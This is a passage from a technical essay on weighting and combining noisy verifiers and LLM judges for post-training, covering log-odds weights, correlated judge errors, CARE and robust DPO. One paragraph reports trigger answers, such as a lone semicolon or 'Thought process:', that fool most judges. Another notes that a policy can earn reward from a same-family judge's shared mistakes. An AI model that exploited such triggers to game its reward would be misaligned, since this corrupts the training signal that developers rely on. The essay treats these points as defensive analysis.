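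*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* shows that the best rule can be a plain majority vote or the strongest source alone. With three better-than-chance sources and even prior odds, it is always one of these two. The strongest source decides if its weight exceeds the other two combined, and otherwise the majority does. The judges from the previous section, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, have weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. B and C have a combined weight of 2.23, slightly more than A's, so the majority should decide. It is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90% for A alone. For the expert and two crowd workers, a majority vote is right only 86.8% of the time, which is worse than using the expert alone.

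### Why an acceptance and a rejection need different weights

A single weight per source works only when the source errs equally often in both directions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore models verifiers with separate false-positive and false-negative rates. The two MATH-500 verifiers in the earlier table of audits, a rule-based checker and a language model judge, come from this paper.

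The calculation below assumes that the checker has a false-positive rate of 1%, although its measured rate is zero. Even a checker that accepts none of 300 wrong answers could plausibly have a true rate of 1%, and using a rate of zero would give the checker's acceptance infinite weight, which no amount of contrary evidence could overturn.

| Verdict | Good responses that get it | Bad responses that get it | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
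|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 89.6% | 1.0% | 89.6 | +4.50 |
| Checker rejects | 10.4% | 99.0% | 0.105 | −2.25 |
| Judge accepts | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.49 | +0.91 |
| Judge rejects | 16.2% | 66.4% | 0.244 | −1.41 |

The checker's acceptance is worth twice as much as its rejection, while the judge's rejection is worth more than its acceptance. Assuming independent errors, the probability that a response is correct is then:

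| Checker | Judge | If half of all responses are correct | If 80% are correct | Share of responses, if 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 99.6% | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| Accepts | Rejects | 95.6% | 98.9% | 11.7% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 21% | 51% | 13.6% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 2.5% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

Using one weight per source would make the two kinds of disagreement symmetric. When half of responses are correct, the checker is right 94.3% of the time and the judge 75.1%, so their weights would be 2.81 and 1.10. With these weights, a response would have an 85% chance of being correct if only the checker accepted it and a 15% chance if only the judge did, but the true figures are 96% and 21%. When 80% of responses are correct, the same weights would give a response accepted only by the judge a 42% chance of being correct instead of the true 51%, which reverses the decision.

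With these error rates, the judge should overturn the checker's acceptance only if fewer than about 4% of responses are correct, and the checker's rejection only if more than 79% are. Between those rates, the best yes-or-no decision is the checker's, although the judge's verdict still changes how confident one should be. The 4% figure depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers instead of 1%, the judge should overturn its acceptance whenever fewer than 19% of responses were correct, which is common on hard prompts.

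Likelihood ratios also work for sources that do more than accept or reject. For a reward model, the ratio compares how often good responses score close to the observed score with how often bad responses do. For the compile rule from the previous section, suppose that every good program and 80% of bad ones compile. When a program compiles and the rule abstains, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, which gives a weight of 0.22.

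### When reliability depends on the item

A source's overall error rates can be a poor guide to its reliability on a particular item. In GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced for labelling images, the log-odds of a correct label are the source's ability times the item's easiness, $\alpha_m\beta_i$, so this product is also the source's weight on that item. At even prior odds, the total for an item is

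$$\beta_i\sum_m v_m\alpha_m$$

Easiness multiplies every vote on an item by the same positive number, so it changes how confident the result is but not which label wins. GLAD's benefit is better estimates of ability, because sources get little credit for being right about items that everybody gets right.

A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Fifty simulated labellers classified 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone got the easy images right. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. Averaged over all the images, the bad labellers look respectable, at 77% against 97.5%, and the log-odds rule would give a good labeller about three times the weight of a bad one. On the hard images, the only ones where anybody disagrees, the ratio should be 18. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, the Dawid–Skene model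 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper puts the ratio of good to bad labellers at 25 to 1, but the results only make sense if it was the reverse. With 48 good labellers, a majority vote would almost never have been wrong.)

GLAD also beat majority voting in a small test with real workers. Twenty workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority voting.

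GLAD still assumes that the better of two sources is better on every item, so it can't describe verifiers that are good at different subjects, as Weaver's seemed to be. Describing them requires separate error rates for each subject, each estimated from fewer items.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, from October 2026, estimates the risk that a panel of judges has chosen the wrong one of two answers on a given item, without using ground-truth labels. A fitted model predicts each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts. The estimated risk rises when the pooled prediction is close to even, when a judge's confidence conflicts with the prediction, and when swapping the order of the answers or rewording the instructions changes the verdicts. (Two of the five benchmarks had no data on such changes.) The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong across all items, and across the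 half that each method ranked safest.

| Benchmark | Judges | All items | Safest half, by Dawid–Skene probability | Safest half, by the new risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17 | 34.3% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (detecting hallucinations) | 6 | 19.4% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23.0% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
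| LLMEval² (mixed tasks) | 5 | 21.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

The last two rows use only 83 and 40 test items per trial. In the larger tests the new score is clearly better, partly because it can flag items even when the judges agree. On one Chatbot Arena item the panel was unanimous but wrong, and its verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. If every judge had preferred the wrong answer in both orders, the score would not have flagged the item.

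### Judges on research proposals

A capable model may deserve little weight on an unfamiliar kind of task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance, including some of the best models at general agentic tasks.

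If these percentages were accuracies, the log-odds rule would give a researcher a weight of 1.21 and Fable 5 a weight of 0.41, so three independent judges as accurate as Fable 5 would together count about as much as one researcher. But each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's weight could be anywhere from zero to 0.85. The percentages also measure agreement with one researcher's preference, and they equal accuracy only if that preference is always right.

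Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much emphasis on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. On the 74 pairs where the questions differed, Fable 5 was 69% accurate. A single weight for "Fable 5 on research proposals" would therefore be too high for some pairs and too low for others.

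The researchers' reliability varied too. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for strongly confident preferences and 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points, though the 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used little computation and had no web search. The objection seems fair, so the weights apply to quick readings by both the researchers and Fable 5.

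### Soft labels, hard votes and abstention

Once the verdicts have produced a probability $q$ that a response is good, a developer can train on $q$ itself (a soft label), round it to 0 or 1 (a hard vote), or leave the response out (abstention).

When 80% of all responses are correct, $q$ is 0.51 for responses that the checker rejected and the judge accepted. A hard vote labels all of these responses correct and is wrong about half of them, yet training treats them exactly like responses with a $q$ of 0.999. With the usual logistic loss, the size of the update is proportional to the gap between the label and the model's estimate. If the model being trained is a classifier that currently gives such a response a 50% chance of being correct, the gap is 0.5 for the hard label and 0.01 for the soft one.

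A hard vote also needs a cut-off for how probable it must be that a response is good before it is accepted. A cut-off of 50% is right only if accepting a bad response does as much harm as rejecting a good one. If it does four times as much harm, the cut-off should be 80%.

In the same example, the hard vote mislabels 8.2% of all responses, only slightly fewer than the 8.5% that the checker mislabels alone. Leaving out the one ambiguous group removes 13.6% of the data and cuts the error rate among the rest to 1.8%. But it also removes 8.7% of all correct responses, those that the checker wrongly rejects. If the checker rejects them because of their notation, the remaining training data will contain few examples showing that such notation is acceptable.

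If the classifier already gives a response a 95% chance of being correct, a soft label of 0.51 lowers that estimate, while abstention leaves it unchanged. Lowering the estimate helps only if the response contains no clue that the checker and the judge both missed.

Some direct evidence suggests that all-or-nothing decisions waste information. In test-time reinforcement learning, a policy trains on problems that have no answer key and treats the most common answer among its own samples as correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a small language model that rewrites each solution's calculations as a Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution passes and gets several votes instead of one. On AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 15.8% after training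 with equal votes and 20.8% when each passing solution had five votes. Giving passing solutions two votes did almost as well, while counting only the passing solutions was less reliable than either weighting.

The verifier was right about 73% of the time, and Gupta and Joshi note that only 25 to 39% of the solutions it passed were correct. A passing solution was therefore still more likely to be wrong than right. It deserved extra votes anyway, because solutions that failed were wrong even more often. (The weighted vote still ends in a hard label, since whichever answer wins counts as fully correct.)

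Abstention makes more sense when nothing supports any of the candidates. When few of a policy's samples agree, the method in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) has the model check the leading answers and skips the training update if none passes. For panels of judges, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* reports that keeping only the safest 80% of items raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, and keeping only the safest half raised it by 12.2. These averages cover five ways of combining the votes, including Dawid–Skene and GLAD, so better weights do not make abstention redundant.

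### When a weight is a probability

A weight of 2.20 corresponds to a 90% chance of being right, because $1/(1+e^{-2.20})=0.90$. This conversion works only for weights that are log-odds. Doubling every weight in a vote at even prior odds leaves every winner unchanged, but it raises the expert's weight to 4.40, which would imply an accuracy of 98.8%. We therefore can't reliably infer how often a source is right from weights that someone tuned to pick good winners. Liao and colleagues tuned their five votes this way, and explain that without the answers they couldn't calculate the probability that a passing solution was correct. Rescaling weights to add up to one doesn't make them probabilities either. The expert and two workers would get 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, even though the expert is right 90% of the time.

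Even when a source's error rates are known, the probability that its verdict is right still depends on the share of responses that are correct. The checker's rejections are right 90.5% of the time when half of all responses are correct, but only 70% of the time when 80% are correct.

Vote shares can easily be misread in the same way. If 60% of a policy's samples give the same answer, that answer doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of being correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two problems with majority votes. The sample may be too small to show the policy's most common answer, or that answer may be wrong. Drawing more samples helps only with the first problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

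Some weights express how much a goal matters rather than how reliable a source is. A developer who gives accuracy and tone half the reward each considers them equally important, which is different from thinking each has a 50% chance of being the real goal. If the judge of tone turns out to be careless, the developer should lower its reliability weight, but tone matters as much as before. The log-odds rule also doesn't apply to annotators who disagree because they value different things, since Nitzan and Paroush assume that all the voters share a goal.

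A labelled sample can be used to check the combined probability $q$. About 80% of the responses with a $q$ near 0.8 should be good. The check can fail if the error rates or the share of good responses are wrong, or if the sources' errors aren't independent. For example, if nine judges are each right 70% of the time and all accept a response, the formula gives it a 99.95% chance of being good at even prior odds. If the nine always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 70%.

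## What if the sources make the same mistakes?

Real language models make partly correlated errors. Shared errors inflate the estimates of reliability, because those estimates treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. They also distort the vote, because the same mistake counts several times.

### Two near-copies and one independent judge

Suppose judges A and B are two versions of the same model. Each is right 70% of the time, and they give the same verdict on 96% of responses. Judge C is right 80% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with theirs. Half of the responses are good, and every judge errs equally often on good and bad ones. On 1,000 responses, the average result is:

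| | A and B both right | A and B both wrong | A and B split |
|---|---|---|---|
| C right | 544 | 224 | 32 |
| C wrong | 136 | 56 | 8 |

Without labels, a developer sees only the pattern of agreement. A and B agree on 96% of responses, and C agrees with each of them on 62%. The pairwise method from earlier turns these figures into accuracies:

$$a_A = a_B = \sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.24}{0.24}} \approx 0.96, \qquad a_C = \sqrt{\frac{0.24\times0.24}{0.92}} \approx 0.25$$

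That gives A and B an estimated accuracy of 98% and C only 62.5%, although C is the most accurate of the three. The log-odds weights are 3.87 each for A and B and 0.51 for C. On the 360 responses where C disagrees with the other two, the calculation puts the chance that A and B are right at 99.9%, but they are right on only 136 of them, or 38%.

Collecting more responses won't reveal the problem. Three independent judges with accuracies of 98%, 98% and 62.5% would produce exactly the same pattern, so the Dawid–Skene model fits the data perfectly even though it is wrong. A fourth judge, D, would help if it is independent of the others and right 80% of the time. The trio A, C and D then gives A an accuracy of 70%, while A, B and C still gives it 98%. That conflict is a warning sign, but taking the median over all trios doesn't resolve it, because two of A's three trios include B.

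Even knowing the true accuracies wouldn't fix the vote. The log-odds weights would be 0.85 for A, 0.85 for B and 1.39 for C, so A and B, which are near-copies, would still outvote C by 1.69 to 1.39. The weighted vote is right on 712 responses, compared with 800 for C alone. The mistake is to add the weights of A and B. When they agree, they are right 680 times and wrong 280 times, so their shared answer deserves a weight of 0.89, only slightly more than the 0.85 for either source alone.

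### The effective number of votes

Suppose $n$ judges have equally variable errors and every pair has the same error correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$ times the variance of a single judge's error. A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples whose members resemble one another. For two judges, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, with each wrong verdict scored 1 and each right one 0. For A and B above, the correlation is 0.90, so together they count as 1.05 votes.

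Nine judges with a pairwise correlation of $\rho=0.44$ are equivalent to about $9/(1+8\times0.44)=1.99$ independent votes. As the panel grows, this effective number of votes approaches $1/\rho$, or 2.27, so adding any number of similar judges would contribute less than a third of a vote. The formula describes the variance of an average and assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

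### How similar are the errors of language models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. Overall agreement would have been misleading, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. They therefore took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. The average pair did so 60% of the time on HELM, where choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, where it would give 13%. (Random choice is a low bar. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too.)

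In a regression on the Hugging Face questions, this agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In the HELM regression, when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy than if both are average. A shared developer adds only 2.2 points. Part of the link with accuracy may arise because better models rule out the implausible options and are left with the same plausible wrong answer.

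Kim and colleagues graded language models using another model's answers as the answer key. This method overrated models weaker than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same developer, because it counted their shared mistakes as correct. A policy trained with a judge from its own family could likewise earn reward for mistakes that the two share.

Their measure doesn't work for judges that only accept or reject, since any two judges that are wrong about the same response must have given the same verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) instead measured whether judges err on the same items. Its nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, came from seven developers and judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and AlphaNLI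 asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. For these three, the reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
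| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently. Real majority votes scored 6.8 to 22 points lower. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed on a label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Their unanimous verdicts were therefore about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges with the panel's average accuracy, which would be wrong about 10% of the time (assuming that their errors divide evenly between the two wrong labels).

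Better aggregation barely helped. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 10.5% of the gap to independent voting, a result Dawid–Skene achieved on AlphaNLI. Kohli also used the reference labels to estimate weights that account for the correlations. These weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat all of these methods on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench, although identifying it also required the reference labels.

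The 22-point gap on MNLI probably exaggerates the problem. A third of the items came from those people disagreed on most, and that third included 36 of the 51 items the whole panel got wrong. The reference labels for such items may be doubtful. RewardBench is closer to the judging that post-training needs, and its gap is only 6.8 points, but the judges' errors were most correlated there.

Adding more judges doesn't seem to help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on three language-inference tasks and found that they amounted to between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The figure depends on what is measured, though. At matching how people's votes were split, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human votes.

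### How CARE separates quality from shared biases

If several judges favour long answers, their scores will be correlated partly because of length, not only because of quality. Length is then a confounder, a hidden influence that makes judges agree for reasons other than quality. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate such influences from quality using only the judges' scores. This is possible in principle because judges differ in how strongly they respond to each influence.

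The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, works as follows:

1. It computes $\Theta$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores. An entry of $\Theta$ shows whether two judges' scores are still related once all the other judges' scores are known.
2. It splits this matrix into two parts, $\Theta = S - L$. $S$ is mostly zeros and holds direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model. $L$ has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors acting on many judges account for it. The algorithm looks for the split that fits $\Theta$ with as few links and factors as possible.
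3. It extracts the factors from $L$ as eigenvectors. Each one lists how strongly every judge responds to that factor.
4. It takes the strongest factor to be quality and weights the judges by their response to it.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no quality. It uses $S$ to sort the judges into three groups, with no strong direct links between judges in different groups, then applies the three-source logic to the groups. It has four hidden states instead of two, because a response can be good or bad and the confounder can be present or absent.

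In one check, Zhao and colleagues added two simple programs, sensitive to length and keywords, to a panel of ten language models and two human raters. The first factor loaded on the stronger models and, more moderately, on both humans. The second loaded heavily on one of the programs (0.74) and on a small Gemma model (0.60), but hardly at all on the humans (under 0.1). The method had apparently separated the effect of length from the first factor.

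CARE needs several assumptions to separate quality from confounders without labels. There must be few direct links between judges, and the hidden factors must be independent of one another and affect the judges in clearly different patterns. Quality must also be the strongest shared factor, because the scores alone don't show which factor is quality. In a simulation where most of the scores depended on a confounder, CARE-SVD did no better than chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but it had the correct grouping of judges and some labelled examples to identify quality. If every judge rewarded a confident tone in the same proportion as it rewarded accuracy, neither version could tell the two apart.

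Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 small open models as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six benchmarks with numerical scores. The headline figure is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback compared with majority voting, which is a strange choice for numerical scores. A plain average does much better than majority voting on that benchmark, and CARE's error is 9% lower than the average's. Compared with the best competing method on each of the six benchmarks, CARE reduces error by 3% to 25%. The table gives accuracy on the other six, which cover toxicity and preferences.

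| Benchmark | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best of seven rivals | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

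CARE-Tensor beat every rival on five of the six datasets. CARE-SVD was much less reliable and lost to a simple majority vote on three. Dawid–Skene did 15 points worse than majority vote on both PKU datasets. That would be expected if it had given extra weight to a cluster of similar judges, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

CARE also reduced some exploitable false positives. The test used six worthless answers, called triggers, such as a lone semicolon or the words "Thought process:". The majority of judges accepted these 44 to 67% of the time, depending on the trigger. CARE-Tensor never accepted two of the triggers, but still accepted the other four 37 to 50% of the time.

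### Why do the two papers disagree?

Kohli argues that confounder-aware methods such as CARE face the same limit as any other weighting, but did not run CARE. Zhao and colleagues report large gains from CARE without comparing it with the best single judge. Both sets of results could be right, because CARE may well be the best way to combine a panel of judges even if one of those judges would do better alone.

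The judges were also very different. Zhao and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and small models are probably more easily swayed by length and formatting, to differing degrees. CARE can exploit those differences. Kohli's much stronger judges may share fewer surface biases but more misreadings of the same difficult items. If all of them misread an item in the same way, the error can't be detected from their verdicts. Kohli's judges also gave only labels on every task, whereas CARE had graded scores, which carry more information.

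Zhao and colleagues also used labels to tune CARE. They held out 15% of each dataset for validation and chose CARE's settings by their performance on it. The aggregation uses no labels, but a developer without any couldn't tune it this way.

The papers also measure success differently, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. On RewardBench, Kohli's correlation-aware weights raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1%. That closes only 21% of the gap to independent voting, but it removes 19% of the errors, which would be a respectable result in CARE's tables. Running CARE on Kohli's panel would settle much of the disagreement. For now, CARE looks most useful for panels of weaker judges with known surface biases, and there is little reason to expect it to make nine strong but similar judges as informative as nine independent ones.

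### Choosing sources that fail differently

Halving the average correlation in Kohli's MNLI panel, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise its effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. Adding more judges at the old correlation would not raise them above 2.6, however many were added. So a source that errs on different items is worth looking for, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Choosing judges from different companies isn't a reliable way to avoid shared errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with Jev, a specialised decision model. On 82 of the 83 items that Jev got confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language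 models was the same wrong answer.

Common measures of diversity can mislead as well. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, audited five of them on models answering test questions. One counts how often at least one of two models is wrong, and it tracked the models' average error rate almost perfectly, so choosing a panel by it mostly means choosing worse models. For a majority vote of three, the quantity that matters follows from counting. Let $B$ be the accuracy of the best member, $D$ the average share of items that a pair both get wrong, and $F$ the share that all three get wrong. The vote's gain over the best member is

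$$G = 1 - B - 3D + 2F$$

For judges A, B and C above, $B=0.8$, $D=0.133$ and $F=0.056$, so $G=-0.088$, the same loss of 8.8 points as before. The majority vote beat the best member in 10% of all possible trios in the audit on MMLU-Pro, 5% on TruthfulQA and under 1% on MuSiQue, even though every trio had another member who was right about a question that the best member got wrong.

Replacing a top judge with a weaker one can sometimes make a panel more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and allowed at most two substitutions. On all four datasets, replacing one or two of these judges with models ranked 15th or lower raised the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points when they chose the swaps for diversity. They needed the reference labels to find these swaps. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing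 Model*, build a panel one member at a time, each time adding the model that provides the most information about the answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. Even an accurate model adds almost no information if it is a near-copy of an existing member.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) selects solutions to reasoning problems by consensus among different models, which matched or beat trained verifiers. On AIME 2024, it captured all of the improvement that selection could achieve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that fail on a problem can easily give different answers, whereas two wrong accept-or-reject verdicts on the same solution are always the same. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy made almost no difference.

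For most other judging, a developer needs a labelled sample to find out which sources err on the same items. In Kohli's MNLI data, the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, but the judges were wrong on about a third of them. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time makes only 10 to 15 errors on a sample of that size, too few to show whether another judge shares them.

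## How should preference training treat labels from unreliable annotators?

Many preference datasets record only one annotator's choice for each pair of responses, so no second vote can correct a mistake. Standard preference training treats that choice as correct. A developer can instead change the loss so that the effects of mistakes cancel out on average, or estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and give less weight to the less reliable ones.

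### Correcting the loss when the error rates are known

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, found a loss that makes random mistakes cancel out. Suppose every item is really +1 or −1. A source reports −1 for a share $e_+$ of the items that are really +1, and +1 for a share $e_-$ of the items that are really −1. For accept-or-reject verdicts, these are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Write $\ell(+1)$ and $\ell(-1)$ for the losses that a classifier's current prediction would incur under each label. The corrected losses are

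$$\tilde\ell(+1)=\frac{(1-e_-)\,\ell(+1)-e_+\,\ell(-1)}{1-e_+-e_-},\qquad \tilde\ell(-1)=\frac{(1-e_+)\,\ell(-1)-e_-\,\ell(+1)}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

The denominator is the source's Youden's J. For an item that is really +1, the source reports +1 with probability $1-e_+$ and −1 with probability $e_+$, so the average corrected loss is

$$(1-e_+)\,\tilde\ell(+1)+e_+\,\tilde\ell(-1)=\frac{(1-e_+)(1-e_-)-e_+e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}\;\ell(+1)=\ell(+1)$$

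The $\ell(-1)$ terms cancel, leaving the loss under the true label. The same holds for items whose true label is −1, so the corrected loss is unbiased.

For example, suppose a source flips 20% of labels in each direction, and the classifier gives the true label a probability of 80%. The ordinary logistic loss is 0.22 when the source reports the true label and 1.61 when it reports the wrong one, an average of 0.50. The corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07, which average 0.22, the same as with perfect labels. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that a corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is.

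The correction makes the loss noisier. Its two possible values are further apart than the original ones by a factor of 1/J. If both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, then J is $1-2\varepsilon$ and the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\big[\ell(+1)-\ell(-1)\big]^2$$

Natarajan and colleagues also prove a bound on the trained classifier's error. The part of the bound due to limited data grows as 1/J and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting the noise takes about 1/J² times as many labels.

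| Flip rate | Variance, as a multiple of the squared gap between the two losses | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.44 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.3 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 6.0 | 25 times |
| 45% | 25 | 100 times |

At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and no amount of data helps.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same correction to preferences. A wrong preference label simply swaps the two responses, so a single flip rate $\varepsilon$ is enough. With $L(y_w \succ y_l)$ for the DPO loss on the recorded preference and $L(y_l \succ y_w)$ for the loss on its reverse, robust DPO minimises

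$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w\succ y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l\succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

An earlier heuristic called conservative DPO *adds* the second term and leaves out the division. This is label smoothing, which trains on a softened label, such as 90% instead of 100%. It has the opposite effect from the method above, though it sounds like a milder version of it. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the recorded preference. The table shows how strongly each method pushes $p$ upwards, and what probability the policy would eventually give to the *true* preference if annotators labelled the same pair many times and flipped 40% of the labels.

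| Method | Strength of the push | Final probability of the true preference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-p$ | 60% |
| Conservative DPO | $1-p-\varepsilon$ | 52% |
| Robust DPO | $1-p+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | Approaches 100%, as with perfect labels |

The final probabilities follow from the strengths, assuming the policy can fit the pair freely. Noisy labels already make the policy less certain, and conservative DPO makes it even less certain. Robust DPO pushes the policy harder toward every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

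Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews from IMDb. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive reviews using 10,000 preference pairs, with a sentiment classifier providing the ground truth. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps with the flipped labels, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO with perfect labels also reached 0.99. The correction also helped when they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning, raising the reward from 0.78 to 0.94. Label smoothing raised it to 0.87 in that setting.

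These flips were random, and Chowdhury and colleagues knew their rate. The rate is unknown for Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, so they tried values from 10% to 40% and found that 10% worked best. At that setting, with GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 51.2% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know error rates as the main practical obstacle to such corrections. Natarajan and colleagues also set the rates by cross-validation. A single flip rate treats a careful annotator's label exactly like a careless one's, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a separate flip probability for each pair. A pair at 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% training can favour the response the annotator rejected.

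### RE-PO: learning who is reliable during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each annotator's reliability while the policy trains. It treats whether each label is correct as unobserved, and assumes that annotator $k$ gives a correct label with probability $\eta_k$, which starts at 0.9 in the main experiments.

Checking an annotator requires a second opinion on the same pair. RE-PO gets it from the policy, whose implied scores give a probability $p_i$ that the preference recorded in label $i$ is right. For each batch of labels, training then carries out three steps, which are a form of expectation-maximisation:

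1. It computes the probability that each label is correct, given the policy's opinion and the annotator's reliability. This is the label's weight:
$$w_i=\frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k+(1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$
2. It updates the policy on a soft label, with the weight split between the recorded preference and its reverse:
$$-\big[\,w_i\log p_i+(1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$
3. It moves $\eta_k$ a tenth of the way towards the average weight of that annotator's labels in the batch.

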